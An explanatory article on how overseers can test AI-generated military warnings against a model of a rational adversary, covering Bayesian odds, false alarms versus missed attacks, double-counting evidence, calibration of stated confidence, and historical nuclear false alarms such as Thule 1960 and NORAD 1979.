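# Checking AI judgments against what a rational adversary would do

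## What is a strategic plausibility check?

A strategic plausibility check tests a report that an opponent, such as a rival state or armed group, is attacking, mobilising or deceiving. The person checking asks how likely the opponent would be to act that way. If the action would make little sense for the opponent, that is a reason to distrust the report. Militaries and intelligence services have long reasoned this way about information from human sources and instruments. They can do the same with warnings from AI systems that read images and messages.

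Suppose a government uses an AI system to read satellite images and intercepted messages from a neighbouring state. The system reports that the neighbour will invade within five days, citing three hundred armoured vehicles near the border, a new field hospital, and a series of messages cancelling officers' leave.

Real products come close to this. *Maxar launching AI-powered ‘predictive intelligence’ to spot crises before they happen* (Defense One, 2025) describes software that combines several companies' satellite data and watches hundreds of sites around the world. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites reports that one company's AI predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but found that, as of April 2025, no AI system could predict such events reliably and consistently.

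The invasion report leads from evidence to judgment to action, and an overseer can test each step. The evidence is the images and messages, and the overseer can check whether the vehicles are there and whether officers really sent the messages. The judgment is the inference that the vehicles, hospital and cancelled leave mean an invasion is coming. A strategic plausibility check belongs at this step because the same evidence fits other explanations. Many of the signs that precede an attack also precede a bluff meant to win concessions from a neighbour. The action is whatever the government does next, from warning its allies to striking first. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to treat a model's output as a data point rather than finished intelligence, which keeps the judgment open to testing before anyone acts on it.

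### Four tests, and what each can catch

A *sensor cross-check* confirms a report with a second instrument that works on a different physical principle. SPIE's *Satellite warriors* recounts that just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues saw armoured vehicles on radar satellite images, lining up near the Russian city of Belgorod. One of them soon found a TikTok video of the same vehicles. A radar satellite and a phone camera fail for different reasons, so a glitch in one is unlikely to turn up in the other. American missile warning uses the same principle by pairing infrared satellites with radars, according to Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). A cross-check can expose a report of vehicles that do not exist, but it cannot distinguish an invasion force from an exercise, since the vehicles are real in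 both cases.

An *internal consistency check* looks for contradictions within a report, or between displays that should agree. For example, the system's summary might count three hundred vehicles while its own annotated images show forty, or the messages about leave might date from the previous year. An overseer can find such errors without a second satellite or any knowledge of the neighbour's politics. A cross-check could easily miss them, because a second satellite would also show vehicles near the border. But an internal consistency check can't detect errors in a report that is wrong but coherent.

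The strategic plausibility check can catch a mistaken reading of sound evidence. For example, an AI might count a neighbour's military vehicles correctly but wrongly conclude that an attack is coming, when the neighbour has called up no reserves and is getting most of what it wants through negotiation. Those facts give an overseer a reason for doubt that neither radar nor careful proofreading could provide, even where there is no second sensor. Similar reasoning was part of why the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alarm false in 1983, though Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists other reasons too. The check is of little use against a false report of tanks in a place where real ones would be plausible.

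*Human approval of the action* tests the response. It can stop a bad response to a true report. For example, a pre-emptive strike on a neighbour's capital may be a terrible idea even if the neighbour really is about to invade. Approval tests whether the report is true only to the extent that the approver checks it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need in order to intervene, including authority, relevant skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge an AI's decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes a challenge even less likely. For investigations that use public sources, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes human oversight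 as the safeguard that researchers propose most and evaluate least. Nobody has established when reviewers in that field catch AI errors and when they approve them.

### The check in five steps

1. State the claim. "The neighbour is becoming hostile" gives an overseer nothing to test. "The neighbour will send ground forces across the northern border by Saturday, to seize the border province" fixes the action, the date and the purpose.

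2. List the opponent's aims, beliefs, options and constraints. This list is the *adversary model*. In the example, the neighbour's government wants the province and also wants to survive an election. It believes that the defender's allies would stay out of a war. It could invade, stage an exercise, blockade a port or wait. It has fuel for ten days of fighting, and the ground will thaw next month.

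3. Predict what the opponent would do if the claim were true. An army about to invade has to bring up fuel and ammunition, and bridging equipment if there is a river in the way. American analysts began to write such expectations down in the late 1940s, after a series of Cold War threats that included the Berlin blockade. They called the results indicator lists, according to Grabo (1987), in *Warning Intelligence*, who worked as a strategic warning analyst for thirty years. *Adversary Modeling to Develop Forensic Observables* (2004) applies similar reasoning to computer intrusions: hypothesise an attacker, identify its mission, work out the means it would probably have to use, and derive the traces those means would leave.

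4. Compare the prediction with the report. A mismatch can arise because the opponent has no good reason to act at all. It can also arise because the opponent has a good reason but seems to be acting in a way that would fail, such as invading with a tenth of the troops the task requires. Some signs deserve more weight than others. Tanks near a border fit an invasion and a bluff about equally well. Fresh blood at the field hospital fits an invasion better, since blood spoils and a bluff has little use for it.

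5. Accept the report, doubt it or seek more evidence. To doubt a report is to lower one's confidence in it, by an amount that Bayes' rule can supply, and a doubtful report may still justify precautions. Seeking more evidence takes time. Five days' notice is what Grabo would call strategic warning, meaning warning early enough for countermeasures, and it leaves room for more satellite passes. Tactical warning, which comes when the attack is under way or about to begin, leaves almost none.

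The overseer can also use the adversary model to decide where to look next. If the invasion depends on crossing a river, the next images should cover the depot where the engineers keep their bridges. But an overseer who finds the attack implausible may never order those images. Grabo argues that the United States could have found the Japanese task force before Pearl Harbor if it had made full use of its available reconnaissance, and that such lapses in collection can result from a poor assessment of the threat.

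Step two is the hardest. Balakrishnan and colleagues name the decisions of individuals as one of two main obstacles to AI prediction of geopolitical events, along with scarce and inconsistent data. Even very good classified intelligence seldom reveals what a leader is thinking, and some decisions are impulsive or opportunistic. An analyst with an incomplete model of the adversary can also treat good evidence as a reason for doubt. Grabo describes analysts who grow sceptical because the signs of attack are so plentiful, reasoning that an enemy who wanted surprise would not be so obvious. This is a kind of plausibility check, but it assumes that the enemy could hide its preparations and thinks hiding them is worth the trouble, and the analyst may never have examined either assumption.

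### What "rational" means

The check compares a report with what a rational opponent would do. An opponent is rational here if it chooses well given its own aims and beliefs, even if the aims are repugnant and the beliefs mistaken. Suppose the neighbour's president wrongly believes that the defending army will collapse in three days, and cares little about dead conscripts. Invading may then be a rational choice. An overseer who dismisses the report because no sane leader would start such a war has failed to consider what this president believes and values.

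This error, which intelligence analysts call *mirror-imaging*, is to assume that an opponent reasons the way you do and values the same things. The CIA's *Strategies for Analytical Judgment* (1999), a chapter from Richards Heuer's book on the psychology of analysis, warns that American analysts who find foreign behaviour "irrational" have often projected American values onto foreign leaders. To see a leader's options as the leader does, an analyst must also understand the leader's misperceptions.

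Under this broad definition, an overseer who is free to imagine any aims and beliefs can make any action seem rational, so the check rules nothing out. The adversary model therefore needs support from evidence that existed before the alarm, such as the opponent's past conduct and private communications. It also helps to write the model down before comparing it with the report, so that nobody adjusts the neighbour's motives afterwards to explain the tanks.

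Not every hostile act is a considered choice. A local commander may act without orders, or a leader may lash out in anger. Modeling the adversary as a single, calculating decision-maker will therefore underestimate how likely such acts are.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a report of hostile action when there is none. A *missed attack* is real hostile action that the system does not report, or that someone dismisses despite the system's report.

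With a given body of evidence, reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks, and vice versa. Suppose the AI system scores the danger each week from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm above 60. Over 1,000 quiet weeks and 10 weeks that end in an attack, it raises 50 false alarms and misses 1 attack. If the government raised the threshold to 80 to reduce false alarms, there would be only 10 over the same period, but the system would miss 4 attacks. Better evidence, for instance from a new and independent sensor, can reduce both kinds of error.

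The American military openly accepts this tradeoff. Hayes analyses a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction under which operators can make mistaken reports more or less frequent but never eliminate them. Missiles aimed at forces in a region have short flight times, so commanders choose speed and accept more false reports. The instruction allows little room for error, however, in warnings of nuclear attack that go to the president.

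Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and decision-makers do not feel the two harms equally. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* observes that a policymaker who acts on a warning about something that never happens visibly loses political capital or gains a reputation for raising false alarms. This tempts officials to wait for certainty. Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that waiting can be disastrous. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's problem as a repeated choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more, given the probability of each scenario, the signals so far and the lead time a response would need.

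A strategic plausibility check still involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. If an overseer applies it only to alarms, it reduces false alarms, but the overseer misses an attack whenever the check leads them to dismiss a true report. To catch attacks that the AI system has overlooked, the overseer must also apply the check to reassuring reports. For example, if a neighbouring country has every reason to invade this month and the system reports nothing unusual, that report deserves a second look too.

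### A method without a settled name

The check has no settled name and no literature of its own. The closest named method is *situational logic*, which the CIA chapter describes as the most common way for intelligence analysts to work. The analyst identifies a foreign actor's goals and explains why that actor believes certain means will achieve them. Analysts use this reasoning to explain and forecast events, while a strategic plausibility check uses it to test an existing report. The check shares a weakness that the chapter identifies in situational logic, which is that it treats each case as unique. An analyst focused on the neighbour's motives may never ask how often build-ups like this one have ended in war.

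The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 manual for analysts, starts from the difficulty of reading adversaries' intentions, especially concealed ones. Of its twelve techniques, Red Team Analysis is the closest to a plausibility check, though none has that name. In it, analysts take the opponent's role and reason from its position. This can supply the adversary model for step two, but analysts would still have to compare that model with a particular report.

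Evidence about how well the check works has to come from neighbouring fields. Intelligence analysis has experiments on analysts' methods and a long record of failures. Nuclear warning has real alarms that somebody had to judge within minutes. Anomaly detection, the branch of computer science that deals with unusual data, has ways to calculate how far an observation departs from what one should expect. The concept in that field closest to the check is the *contextual anomaly*, an observation that is ordinary in itself but abnormal in its circumstances. For example, an image of three hundred armoured vehicles on a training ground would be routine during the annual summer exercise but anomalous in February, when no exercise was scheduled.

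## How much should implausibility count against an alarm?

An overseer who finds a report of an attack implausible should usually believe it less, and Bayes' rule gives how much less. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If the probability of an attack is 20%, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

Call an attack A, the absence of one N, and the evidence E. The probability of an attack given the evidence is P(E|A) × P(A) / P(E), where P(E|A) means the probability of the evidence if there is an attack. The probability of no attack given the same evidence is P(E|N) × P(N) / P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves:

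P(A|E) / P(N|E) = P(A) / P(N) × P(E|A) / P(E|N)

The odds of an attack after the evidence equal the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the report is true divided by its probability if the report is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The odds before the evidence come from the *base rate*, which is how often attacks happen.

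Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes the CIA's early trials of this method. An analyst estimates how likely the latest evidence would be if war were imminent and how likely it would be if war were not. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of war. If a neighbour is twice as likely to move troops to the border when war is imminent, the troop movement doubles the odds. The same movement barely changes the odds once the neighbour has issued threats and put its army on alert. By then, Zlotnick notes, the main alternative to invasion is heavy pressure without an invasion, which would also bring troops to the border, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

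### The alarm and its content

An alarm gives an overseer two facts: that it went off, and what it showed. The likelihood ratio splits the same way:

ratio for the whole report = ratio for the alarm × ratio for its content, given that there was an alarm

The ratio for the alarm depends on how often the detector catches real attacks and how often it goes off when there is no attack. The ratio for the content depends partly on what a real attack would look like. An adversary model predicts this, so a strategic plausibility check helps estimate the content ratio. Whether the opponent has any reason to attack belongs in the odds before the alarm.

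Suppose a country runs a missile-warning system. The figures here are invented. Attacks come once a century on average, or 0.01 times a year, and the system detects 99% of them. It also raises two false alarms a year. On any given day, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 36,500. The system raises an alarm on 99% of days with an attack and about 0.55% of days without one, a likelihood ratio of about 181. Multiplying the daily odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 202 that an alarm is real. The yearly averages of 0.0099 true alarms and 2 false ones give the same odds more quickly.

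An attacker who fears retaliation would try to destroy as many of the defender's weapons as possible in the first strike, so it would be unlikely to start with only five missiles. Suppose the overseer's display shows five missiles in 1% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms, and thousands in 80% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms.

| What the overseer knows | Share of real attacks | Share of false alarms | Ratio for the content | Odds of attack |
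|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm, nothing more | – | – | – | 1 to 202 |
| Five missiles | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | about 1 to 10,000 |
| Thousands of missiles | 80% | 10% | 8 | about 1 to 25 |

An already doubtful alarm is fifty times less likely to be real if it shows only five missiles. A rational attacker would send thousands, but even an alarm showing thousands raises the probability of attack to only about 4%, because real attacks are so rare.

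Implausibility alone does not lower the odds that an attack is real. If only one false alarm in a thousand showed five missiles, that display would be ten times as common in real attacks as in false alarms. Seeing it would raise the odds to about 1 to 20, however foolish the attack looked. The overseer therefore needs to know how the detector tends to fail as well as how the opponent tends to think. But a new AI system may have few recorded failures to learn from.

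The base rate is also uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an earlier application of the method to American warning systems, cautions that the probabilities may be fuzzy because they rest on so little evidence. If attacks were ten times as frequent as in the example, all three odds in the table would be about ten times higher. The ratios for the content would stay the same, so two overseers who disagree about the base rate can still agree on how much five missiles should change their minds.

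### When the adversary model may be wrong

The 1% figure for five missiles is a judgment about the opponent, and it could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. A calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability has to include the case where it isn't:

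P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

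The same calculation limits how far an adversary model can discredit an alarm. Suppose the overseer's model gives a five-missile display a probability of only 0.001 in a real attack, while half of false alarms look like that. If the model is right, the display favours a false alarm by 0.5 / 0.001, or 500 to 1. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and that if it is, the probability of five missiles in a real attack is 0.3. The model could be wrong because the opponent means to blind the defender's radars before the main attack, for example, or because a rebellious commander controls only a few launchers. The overall probability of five missiles in a real attack is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0309, and the ratio in favour of a false alarm falls from 500 to about 16. Starting from 1 to 202, the odds of attack become about 1 to 3,300 rather than 1 to 101,000.

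The ratio in favour of a false alarm can never exceed *f* / (*e* × *q*), where *e* is the chance that the model is wrong, *q* is the probability of the reported act if it is wrong, and *f* is the share of false alarms that look like this one. In the example this bound is about 17, even if the model rules out a five-missile attack completely. More confident reasoning within the model therefore adds almost nothing to the argument for a false alarm. To strengthen that argument, the overseer needs better reasons to trust the model itself.

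How large should *e* be? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and they treat this as a lower bound on the share with serious flaws. They also suggest dividing soundness into the soundness of the background theory, the particular model and the calculation. For an adversary model, these might be the belief that the opponent pursues its aims sensibly, the list of its aims and constraints, and the inference from that list to a prediction. An overseer who was 97%, 94% and 99% sure of these parts would be only about 90% sure that all three hold, so a 10% chance of error is not especially pessimistic.

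A second, independent argument helps. If two adversary models each had a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the ratio would recover to about 125. But analysts who have read the same intercepts and trained in the same service are likely to make the same mistakes.

The bound can also be tighter than it looks, because the chance of error that matters is the chance that the model is wrong *given that an attack is under way*. That may be far higher than on an ordinary day. Suppose the opponent would attack in only 0.1% of years if the model is right, but in 9.1% of years if it is wrong. With a 10% chance of error, the average is the 1% a year in the example, but 91% of the attacks would come from an opponent whom the overseer had misread. Five missiles would then have a probability of about 0.27 in a real attack, and would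 be less than twice as likely in a false alarm. The odds of attack would be about 1 to 370. Ord and colleagues similarly reason that if their one-in-a-billion catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the reassuring argument would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

If a model puts the probability of an attack close to zero, doubt about the model should raise that estimate, because almost any alternative model would give a higher one. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate close to certainty. When the estimate is moderate, doubt could just as well lower it as raise it.

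### Counting the same evidence twice

Each piece of evidence should change the odds only once. Suppose an AI system reads diplomatic messages as well as satellite images. Relations with the neighbour are calm, so the system divides the odds of attack by ten and reports odds of 1 to 4. If an overseer then divides by ten again because relations are calm, the odds become 1 to 40. The probability has dropped from 20% to about 2% because the same fact was counted twice. To avoid this, the overseer has to know what evidence the system used. The system can report on the images alone, so that the overseer can account for the politics, or the overseer can adjust its full report only for information it did not have.

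Analysts made this kind of mistake long before AI. Zlotnick describes how an analyst's opinion of a hypothesis affects their opinion of a source. In 1962 Cuban refugees reported seeing objects that resembled medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as putting missiles in Cuba might dismiss the refugees as unreliable. But the odds the analyst assigned before seeing the reports already reflect Soviet caution. Using that caution again to discredit the refugees stops their reports from changing those odds.

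In a crisis, counting political tension twice can make an attack look more likely than it is. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair on the practice of NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Political tension could therefore count as one of the two, and a single false alarm from a satellite could then be enough for a high-confidence warning. Tension is a good reason to start from higher odds of an attack, but it can't confirm that missiles are in the air. If leaders who received the warning then raised their estimate because of the tension, they would be counting it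 again.

Often the AI and the overseer share only some of their evidence. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive the right correction for a simplified model in which evidence is a set of clues and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already holds. If the two are equally capable, the logarithm of each one's likelihood ratio should be multiplied by 1 / (1 + overlap) before the two are added. Suppose the AI and the overseer each arrive at a ratio of 1/10 against an attack. With no overlap, the combined ratio is 1/100. If they share half their clues, it is about 1/22, and if they share all of them, it is still 1/10.

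A person who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can become less accurate as the AI improves, because a more capable AI supplies more shared evidence to count twice. If the person otherwise gives the AI full weight, this can happen once overlap passes one half. Some distrust of the AI can then protect the person from the error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the same mistake and finds that it does no harm when there is no overlap.

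An experiment with 227 professional radiologists suggests that experts do make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave them chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help. Diagnosis differs from military warning, but the result supports giving overseers evidence that the AI lacks.

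### What a confidence figure means

The label "99% confidence" on a report could mean that the detector catches 99% of attacks, but an overseer may take it to mean that an attack is 99% likely. The missile-warning system in the example catches 99% of attacks, yet only about one in 203 of its alarms is real.

The figure could also be a score that was accurate on the training data, where attacks may have been far more common than in reality. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) corrects for this in medical classifiers by converting the score to odds, dividing by the odds of the condition in the training data, and multiplying by its odds in the real population. If developers trained a warning system on equal numbers of attacks and quiet days, a score of 99% would mean odds of 99 to 1 in the training data. If the real odds of an attack on any given day are 1 to 36,500, the corrected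 odds are about 1 to 370, a probability below 0.3%. The correction assumes that real attacks and real quiet days look like the ones in training.

That assumption is shaky for nuclear warning. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that missile launches are so infrequent that developers would have to train warning systems on simulations. They would then choose the base rate themselves, and any errors in their intelligence about foreign missiles would carry over into the training data. A long record of correct output also offers little reassurance, because in the example a system that reported "no attack" every day would be right on 99.997% of days.

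Language models can also state their confidence in words, but they often overstate it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10% of the problems. Overconfidence also varies by developer. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's highest-confidence answers came with about 98% stated confidence and were right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's answers were close to calibrated unless the relevant evidence was buried. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

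Stated confidence may still be useful evidence. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. An overseer can treat the stated confidence as part of the alarm's content and check how often it accompanies true and false alarms. In a hypothetical example, if a system states 98% confidence in 90% of its true alarms and 60% of its false ones, that statement multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by 1.5, which would move them from 1 to 202 to about 1 to 135. For rare events such as invasions, though, there may be too few true alarms to measure these rates.

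### Acting on a small probability

Given the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack, a government can calculate how probable an attack must be before it should act. If *p* is the probability of attack, acting is the better choice when *p* × (cost of a missed attack) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Rearranged, the rule is to act when:

odds of attack > cost of acting on a false alarm / cost of failing to act on a real attack

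The threshold probability is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss. Agarwal and colleagues use the same rule for a radiologist deciding whether to treat a condition as present.

Each possible response has its own threshold for how likely the alarm must be to be true. Suppose that moving leaders to shelters and ordering more satellite passes does one unit of harm if the alarm is false and prevents a thousand units if it is true. The threshold is then odds of 1 to 1,000 that the alarm is true. A display of thousands of missiles, at 1 to 25, is far above that threshold, even though the alarm is about 96% likely to be false. The threshold for launching missiles in return might be even odds or higher, since starting a nuclear war by mistake could be at least as bad as failing to retaliate. The odds for every display in the example are far below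 that.

Doubt about the adversary model can change the decision even when an attack remains very unlikely. The five-missile alarm does not justify the precautions if the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, but it does if they are 1 to 370, the figure when most attacks would come from an opponent the overseer had misread.

Precautions are most attractive when a government can reverse them. Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, under which a president who receives a warning could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. The president might ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep bombers on the ground to limit the risk of escalation. They acknowledge that an adversary could fake an attack across several systems, provoke the order and then cut the communications needed to cancel it. Any estimate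 of the harm from a false alarm should include the risk of escalation, which can far outweigh the fuel and overtime a precaution uses.

### The Pearl Harbor model

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell use the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 to illustrate their Bayesian model of when to warn and when to wait.

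The model starts with the opponent's intentions. Using American documents from the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell considered six possible targets for Japan's aircraft carriers, with orders to attack either immediately or after a delay. They put the probability that the target was Manila Bay at 85.5%, and Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is, at 9.5%. They then divided the Pacific into triangles and estimated how the carriers would move between them every twelve hours, depending on the target and the urgency of the orders.

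The United States had intercepted no radio traffic from the carriers since 26 November, and American naval intelligence concluded that they were still in home waters. The model instead assigns a probability to silence in each location: 80% in home waters or the open ocean, 50% near a target, and 20% around the Japanese-held islands, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. It also allows for either of two American listening stations not working. As the silence went on, the model's probability of an immediate attack on Oahu rose and its probability of an attack on Manila Bay fell.

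The last inputs are costs and lead times. A surprise attack on Oahu has a cost of 1, and an alert there has a cost of 0.00001. The fleet needs two days' notice to respond. Every twelve hours the model calculates the expected cost of issuing each type of alert now or at any later time. If issuing an alert now has the lowest expected cost, the analyst should issue it. Otherwise the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation. The model discounts future costs by 1.5% a day because American commanders wanted to delay war until reinforcements arrived.

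With these inputs, the model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. The estimated probability of an attack there was then too small to see on the graph. Even on 6 December it was only 2.5% for the following week, and Manila Bay remained the more likely target throughout. The model recommends the alert because losing the fleet would be far worse than going on alert.

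This does not show that a Bayesian analyst in 1941 would have raised the alarm. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed the burden of an alert against the harm of a missed attack, so they chose the figures from their own sense of history, knowing that the attack had happened. The date of the alert depends especially on how much harm they assign to a missed attack. They also assume that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That favours warning, because waiting only postpones the burden of an alert. In most crises an attack may never come, and a government that waits may avoid that burden altogether.

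The calculation took about 14,000 probability judgments, most filled in by automatic rules, but it could not reveal that the analyst's starting beliefs were wrong. The model also issues alerts only for attacks that someone has thought to include. Blum and Paté-Cornell took Japan's possible objectives from an American report that did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because other documents contained warnings that Japan might act "unpredictably".

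## What stopped the nuclear false alarms?

American and Soviet warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. The systems were far simpler than today's AI, but the people on duty also had to decide whether to trust them, often within minutes. No government launched a weapon in response. Reasoning about the opponent helped people identify some of the false alarms, but sensors that detected no attack and inconsistencies between displays usually helped more.

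### How American officers sorted alarms

After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a design that checked one type of sensor against another. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and minutes later ground radars tracked the missile itself. NORAD analysed the data in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup centre in Maryland.

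The satellites and one of the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare the sensor data with the output of NORAD's computers.

Officers discussed doubtful data in conference calls at three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

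| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with physical events the sensors detected and with changes to the sensors. Possible threats came up 147 times in eighteen months, or nearly twice a week. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also responded to other sources of heat.

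Two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. Odom told Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have moved to a more urgent call. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

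A second radar is a weaker cross-check than a satellite, because the same debris could look like a missile on both radars. In this case, the second radar detected nothing, and that was enough to end the alarm. Odom does not mention anyone asking why the Soviet Union would fire a single missile into the sea.

The March 1980 alarm came from real missiles, which the Soviet Union launched near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. The early track of one gave a possible landing area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The officers needed to track the missiles for longer to see where they were going, since a second sensor would only have confirmed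 the launch.

### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack. It had detected the rising moon.

In the popular story, Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal who was NORAD's deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. NORAD's intelligence chief replied that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon doubted that the Soviet Union would launch an attack likely to kill its own leader. He also asked whether there was any evidence of preparations for an attack, was told there was none, and stopped the alert from going further. Officers then contacted Thule and learned that the timing of the radar echoes implied very distant targets, although the computer put them about 2,200 miles away.

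If events went that way, a strategic plausibility check stopped the escalation and an internal consistency check helped to expose the error. But little documentary evidence supports this version. The main declassified source is the Institute for Defense Analyses' 1975 history, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) cites that history for a brief account in which the radar picked up "echoes from the moon" and people quickly understood that the report was false. The Archive's account does not mention Slemon or Khrushchev. People could have recognised the error quickly with or without Slemon's question, so the story is possible but unconfirmed.

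Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that in some accounts the people in charge calmly checked the system, while in others there was a "sense of panic".

Wright also writes that the radar's signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but gives no source for the figure. The Archive's account does not include it, and in the popular story the warning instead climbed to the top of a five-level scale. If a computer did produce the figure, it may have been a reasonable measure of the certainty that the radar had detected something. As Wright points out, the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. Nobody designing the system had considered the moon, so a high certainty that something was there became a high certainty of attack.

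### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers had reached the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The content of this alarm would have passed a plausibility check. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how the signatures of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles appeared at all four command posts. A rational attacker would choose those targets, and whoever wrote the test had presumably tried to imitate one. An overseer who compared the display with an adversary model would in effect have been comparing two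 American pictures of a Soviet attack.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown credited the direct lines from the sensors in the explanation he wrote for Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches to match NORAD's display. The radars were also working normally but had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the screen. An officer could still have doubted that the Soviet Union would attack without a crisis first, but Brown did not mention that reasoning.

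This was a sensor cross-check. It was also an internal consistency check, because two displays that should have agreed did not. The absence of detected launches was evidence of a false alarm only because the sensors were working, since a broken satellite would also have shown no launches.

Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared. NORAD officials later told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Hart had asked why nobody informed the president, so the officials had a reason to make the judgment sound easy. According to Brown, NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that the display was false.

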